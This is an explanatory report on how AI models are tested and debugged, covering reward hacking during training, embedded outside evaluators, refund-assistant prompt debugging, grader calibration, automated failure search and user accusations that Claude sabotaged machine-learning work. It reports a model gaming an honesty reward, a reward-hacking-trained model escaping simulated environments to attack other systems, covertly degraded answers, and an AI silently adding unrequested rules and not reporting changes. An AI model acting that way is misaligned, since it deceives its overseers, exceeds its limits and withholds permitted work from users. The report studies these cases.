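Anthropic had already dealt with a case of this. In February 2026 a model in training, Mythos Preview, began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added many disclaimers to raise a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze its collection of training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

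To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating. It then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, in which another language model made up the result of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other organisations' simulated systems. The same model before this training and several released Claude models misbehaved less.

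This experiment is close to the controlled retraining that nobody carried out for the goblins. It shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of recklessness, but not that cheating caused the real incidents, because bad tasks were far more common in the experiment than in Anthropic's normal training. Anthropic does not think cheating was the only cause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

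Almost everything known about these events comes from the companies whose models were involved. In autumn 2026, both companies gave outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares these staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

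OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An outsider who can only send prompts to a finished model would not have found the false police tip, which existed only in Anthropic's records and those of the police. People with access to internal transcripts could look for such cases themselves and count them. Preparing for outside evaluators has already helped, since Anthropic found the set of transcripts containing the January incident while gathering material for METR. An evaluator inside OpenAI could in principle check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the thresholds that GPT-6.1 had missed, if the agreed scope covered that question.

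The right to delay a report may matter more than the right to redact it. GPT-6.2 Astra was released 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a delay of two or three months could make a warning about one model appear after its successor's release. Short release cycles also leave auditors little time with the model, and the games with planted faults showed that they need time.

Independent testers can be careless too. An outside partner built the tests that were online by mistake, and a government institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets. Anthropic's new rules for testers therefore apply to its own staff as well as to outsiders.

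## How companies test models that they did not build

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can study internal transcripts. Most companies that build products on those firms' models can only send text to an API and receive text back, without seeing the weights, the training data or many of the supplier's changes. Their advantage over the supplier is that they know exactly what their product is for, so they can test it against something like a shop's refund policy, which is much closer to a specification than "be helpful".

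### What the builders of agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how such companies work. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about agents in production or a pilot. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and another team's helps engineers sort through incidents.

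Seventeen of the 20 teams used a closed model, and 14 used a model without training it further. They controlled it through the prompt, which people usually wrote by hand, and through the harness.

When Pan and colleagues asked respondents how they evaluate their agents, 74 per cent said that people check the outputs, 52 per cent said they use a model as a grader, and 42 per cent said they use fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods. Only 31 people answered this question, so each figure has a margin of error of at least 15 points. The researchers found many respondents through their own professional networks and events, so the sample may not represent the industry.

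Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring. In some fields, experts need months to build a benchmark, and the result of a decision is known only much later. A mistake by an agent that handles insurance may show only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

Teams compensate by limiting what an agent can do. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Each step carries a small risk, which adds up less over a short run. Some teams let the agent read data but not change it, or gave it only the permissions of the employee using it. These limits reduce the harm from a failure but don't improve the model. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so agents may now have more freedom than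 those in the survey.

### Debugging a refund assistant

Suppose the online shop builds a refund assistant on a rented model. Customers can return goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery. They can exchange sale items but can't get a refund for them unless the items arrive damaged. The assistant reads the request and the order record, then proposes a decision for an employee to approve.

An employee reads 200 conversations and finds 24 wrong decisions. The team groups them into failure modes by how the assistant went wrong, not by what the customer bought. In 11 cases the assistant counted the 30 days from the wrong date. In nine it offered a refund for an undamaged sale item. The other four have nothing obvious in common.

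The team finds in the logs that the 11 date errors occurred because the harness sent the model the order date but not the delivery date. A programmer can fix this like any other bug. For the nine sale items, the model received the right record and policy but misapplied the policy. Nobody at the shop can find out why, so the team tries changing the prompt.

The team writes ten test cases for undamaged sale items, ten for damaged ones and ten for full-price goods, which the assistant already handles well. The model samples its answers, so they can vary, and the team runs each case five times. The assistant must answer "refund", "exchange" or "refuse", so a few lines of code can grade the answers. The team then adds "Sale items can only be exchanged." to the end of the prompt and predicts that only the result for undamaged sale items will change.

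| Correct decisions out of 50 | Original prompt | With the new sentence | With an exception for damaged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged sale items | 32 | 49 | 48 |
| Damaged sale items | 47 | 28 | 47 |
| Full-price items | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The sentence fixes one fault but causes another, which the team finds only because it also tested damaged items. Adding "unless they arrived damaged" fixes both.

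The team chose the words by trial and error. Nobody could have calculated from the prompt that the first sentence would turn 19 correct decisions into wrong ones, and another model might have needed different wording. The rest of the work was more disciplined, because the team changed one thing at a time, predicted the result and included cases that should have stayed the same. The team reproduced the fault and tested the repair, which are two of the five steps of debugging, but it never explained why the model had misapplied the policy.

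If the team can't explain why a prompt works, it may have found a wording that suits these 30 cases and few others. It can guard against this by keeping a second set of cases that nobody looks at while editing the prompt. Even then, a few dozen cases will reveal only large effects, since detecting a drop of 3 points can take thousands of cases.

Shbita and colleagues organise the work into a similar loop of detecting a problem, gathering evidence, analysing the behaviour, making a change and testing again. In one of their cases, models had to turn descriptions into diagrams in a notation called Mermaid. No test for this existed, so the researchers first chose six criteria for a good diagram, including correct syntax and completeness, and had two models from different companies grade the results. Adding worked examples to the prompt then raised the overall score of a small Llama model from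 64.6 to 80.6, and that of an IBM model from 47.0 to 73.9.

### Checking a model that acts as grader

The refund assistant also writes the customer an explanation, and code cannot check whether the explanation is misleading. The shop could use a second model to grade the explanations, but it would have to test that model too, which it can do by having people label a sample of explanations and comparing their labels with the model's.

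Suppose people read 200 explanations and find 20 misleading ones. The grader flags 16 of those 20 and also nine of the 180 good ones. It agrees with the people in 93.5 per cent of cases, which sounds impressive until one notices that a grader that approved everything would agree in 90 per cent. It is more useful to know that this grader catches 80 per cent of bad explanations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. The shop can then correct its results:

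true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the sample, this gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10 per cent, which matches the labels. If the grader flags 8 per cent of explanations after a change to the prompt, the estimated failure rate falls to 4 per cent. That is a 60 per cent reduction, even though the share of explanations flagged fell by only 36 per cent, from 12.5 to 8 per cent.

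With only 20 bad examples, however, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The correction also assumes the grader is as accurate on the new explanations as on the old ones. If the new prompt makes misleading explanations sound more convincing, the grader may miss more of them, so people need to label a fresh sample.

In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a model as a grader combined it with human review. The grader scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the experts would miss cases where the grader was confident but wrong.

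A product can score badly because the evaluation is faulty. When Shbita and colleagues tested models on questions about a set of documents, several models failed on the same part of a benchmark, so the researchers suspected the benchmark and compared the model grader's scores with those of human experts. They then re-examined the reference answers, dropped unreliable measures, added graders and adjusted the grading to match the experts more closely. The correctness scores of four models rose by 14 to 16 points, though the researchers reported no change to the models. A company that trusted the old scores might have spent weeks rewriting a prompt that already worked. A grader adjusted to agree with experts should also be tested against expert labels that were not used in the adjustment.

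### Searching for failure modes automatically

The refund team began with mistakes that customers had already encountered. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that looks for new mistakes. ProbeLLM only sends questions to the model and reads the answers, so it can test closed models.

The search starts with questions from an existing benchmark, though a company could supply its own. A second language model, the generator, then writes new questions in one of two ways. In Macro mode, it looks at typical questions from the search so far and writes one on a different topic, to find new areas where the model being tested fails. In Micro mode, it makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name, to check whether a single failure is part of a pattern.

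Each mode builds its own tree. A node in the tree holds a question, its correct answer, the tested model's answer and the verdict, and new questions branch off from the one that prompted them. To choose where to continue, ProbeLLM scores each branch v below a node u:

score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of new questions tried from that point, E is the number the model got wrong, and β sets how strongly the search favours branches it has hardly explored. Suppose β is 1 and ProbeLLM has tried 20 questions below a node. A branch about dates has produced six failures in 12 attempts, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A branch about exchange rates has produced none in two attempts, but it scores 0 + 1.22 = 1.22 because it has been tried so little. The search therefore tries exchange rates next. If two more attempts there find no failure, it goes back to dates.

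A search for failures also tends to turn up bad questions, because a tested model is marked wrong on any question whose official answer is wrong. ProbeLLM therefore uses only questions with a definite answer. The generator can run Python code and search the web to work out that answer, and GPT-5.2 compares the tested model's reply with it. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and the reliability of the verdicts. However, GPT-5.2 was also the generator in the main experiment, so it could make some of the same mistakes when writing the answers and when grading the replies.

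To group the failures, ProbeLLM first has a language model describe what went wrong in each answer. It converts the question and this description into a vector, then looks for dense clusters of vectors. Using the question alone would tend to group failures by subject. For each cluster, ProbeLLM shows a language model a few typical failures and some at the cluster's edge. Each edge case is paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right, which helps the language model describe the limits of the failure. In the refund tests, questions about a damaged and an undamaged sale item would make a good pair.

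Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. For four of the models, they compared the clusters with those from the benchmarks alone:

| Tested model | Benchmarks: clusters | Benchmarks: average size | ProbeLLM: clusters | ProbeLLM: average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
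| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

ProbeLLM found more clusters than the benchmarks did, and not simply because it collected more failures. For Llama, each method grouped about 240 failures, and for DeepSeek and Claude, ProbeLLM grouped fewer. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and grouped them again, few clusters contained failures from both.

The Llama model got 71 to 90 per cent of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on the starting benchmark, compared with 38 to 67 per cent of those from an earlier tool called AutoDetect. Finding a test case cost less than 10 US cents. Fine-tuning models on 150 to 200 of the failures improved their answers to error-prone questions without lowering their scores on ordinary benchmarks.

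These error rates measure how well the program finds hard questions, not how often customers would see a mistake. ProbeLLM also left many failures ungrouped, setting aside 37 per cent of Llama's and about half of Claude's as noise that fitted no cluster. Because ProbeLLM needs definite answers, the shop could use it to test refund decisions but not the tone of the explanations.

### When the supplier changes the model

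A company may have to start its testing again when its supplier releases a new model. Pan and colleagues found that teams' prompts, harnesses and tests become tied to the behavior of a particular model. Even a more capable new model can break an agent, so one team kept an old model running beside the new one. Teams also avoided fine-tuning, partly because they would have to repeat it for each new version.

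Silent updates are worse than announced ones, because the customer doesn't know there is anything to retest. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists them among the causes of "model drift", a change in a model's outputs when the company using it has changed nothing. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents of all kinds and found that monitoring and evaluation had failed to detect 53 per cent of them. These incidents are not a representative sample, because they all ended up in court or in a public report. In one example that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

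A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model decides when to replace it, so there is no risk of a silent update. The company can also inspect the model's internal workings. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, an add-on that IBM made for the program vLLM. It lets developers inspect and steer a model as it runs. IBM gives the imaginary example of a bank whose assistant names a rival's product 1 per cent of the time. Developers would give the tool examples of the error, and it would identify the connections that seemed responsible and apply a correction. IBM offers no measured result for this case. Steering only partly repaired misaligned models, so the bank would still need to test for side effects.

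Being able to train the model may help more. Shbita and colleagues had an IBM model write database queries in GraphQL. It got about 20 per cent right, and better prompts raised this only to 27 per cent. To find out whether the model could do the task, the researchers trained it on the test questions themselves, and its accuracy rose to 96 per cent. That score does not measure how well the model answers new questions, but it suggested that the model lacked examples rather than ability. Training on 10,000 separate examples then raised accuracy to 50 per cent, and mixing those with about a million general examples raised it to 60 per cent. A company that could change only the prompt could not have found the cause or raised accuracy above 27 per cent.

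Few companies choose open models for this reason. Only three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues studied used them, either to save money or because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. IBM cites a ranking in which 84 of the 150 best models had open weights, but only one of those was in the top ten.

### Did Claude sabotage its users' work?

In November 2026, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. They had some reason to suspect a hidden restriction, because Anthropic had introduced one five months earlier, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The restriction was meant to limit the model's use in developing rival language models. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, quoted in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026). Instead of refusing,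 the system would weaken the model's answers by altering the prompt, steering the activations or applying a light form of fine-tuning.

Researchers were furious, and Anthropic ended the secrecy the next day, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. When a request triggers it in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice, according to the revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). For requests made through the API, the API returns a refusal with its own label, according to *Claude als Saboteur?* (KIberblick, 2026). Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the restriction.

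The new accusations began on 24 November, when the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) describes a comparison that another developer, Astropulse, posted three days later, between an image model built with Claude after 24,000 training steps and one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects, and reported that Gemini found harmful changes by Claude and that removing them made one program 1.6 times faster. Jake Kozloski, the head of a dating company, said that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

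Edwin Arbus replied for Anthropic that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He suspected that some of the reports showed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. This also happens with Opus 5.5, which was trained without the limits placed on the new model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic had announced those limits when it launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, saying it had held back some research skills in training, including improving the architecture of language models. Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas. Arbus said that Anthropic does not weaken answers about AI research while the model is serving users.

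A user who sees only bad code cannot tell these explanations apart, but each predicts something different:

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden interference while the model is running | The same weights do better without it | Anthropic, or someone with access to its servers |
| Skills limited in training | Fable 5.2 does no better than Opus 5.5 on certain research tasks | Outsiders, by running both models |
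| Overcaution | Claude follows rules that the user never gave, in other kinds of work too | A user with the full session record |
| Ordinary mistakes | Other companies' models make similar ones | Outsiders, by repeating the task |

The published evidence does poorly on these tests. Astropulse compared two projects, and many choices made during the work could have produced the difference. The Gemini audit relied on a model grader that nobody had checked. One way to check it would be to mix code from several models, with the names removed, and count how often Gemini also finds "sabotage" in the work of the others. Schirano reported that Claude admitted to making mistakes, but Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that models nearly always apologise to an angry user, even after good work.

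Breunig found no full session records or repeatable experiments among the accusations. Breunig suggests instead that because developers want agents to work without constant questions, agents make many decisions alone, and a decision the user dislikes can look like sabotage. In Breunig's own experiments, a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without saying so. Telling Claude to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. GPT and GLM models had behaved similarly, which suggests the fault was not specific to Claude.

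Kozloski's account fits overcaution better than a plan to hold back competitors, because a dating service does not compete with Anthropic. If the account is accurate, Claude agreed to add a rule, later removed it and did not report the change. Many people would object to the rule, but Claude could have refused openly. A silent change is a serious fault for someone debugging a product, whatever caused it.

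Outsiders could settle part of the dispute by giving several models the same projects, running each many times and having reviewers judge the code without knowing which model wrote it. This would show whether Claude does worse on machine-learning work than on other programming of similar difficulty. But it would not show whether the cause was a limit from training or hidden interference, because both could produce the same scores. Someone running an open model on their own computers could at least rule out interference by the supplier. Claude's users have to rely on Anthropic, which asked them for their session IDs so that it could investigate. As of 28 November, KIberblick knew of no independent investigation.
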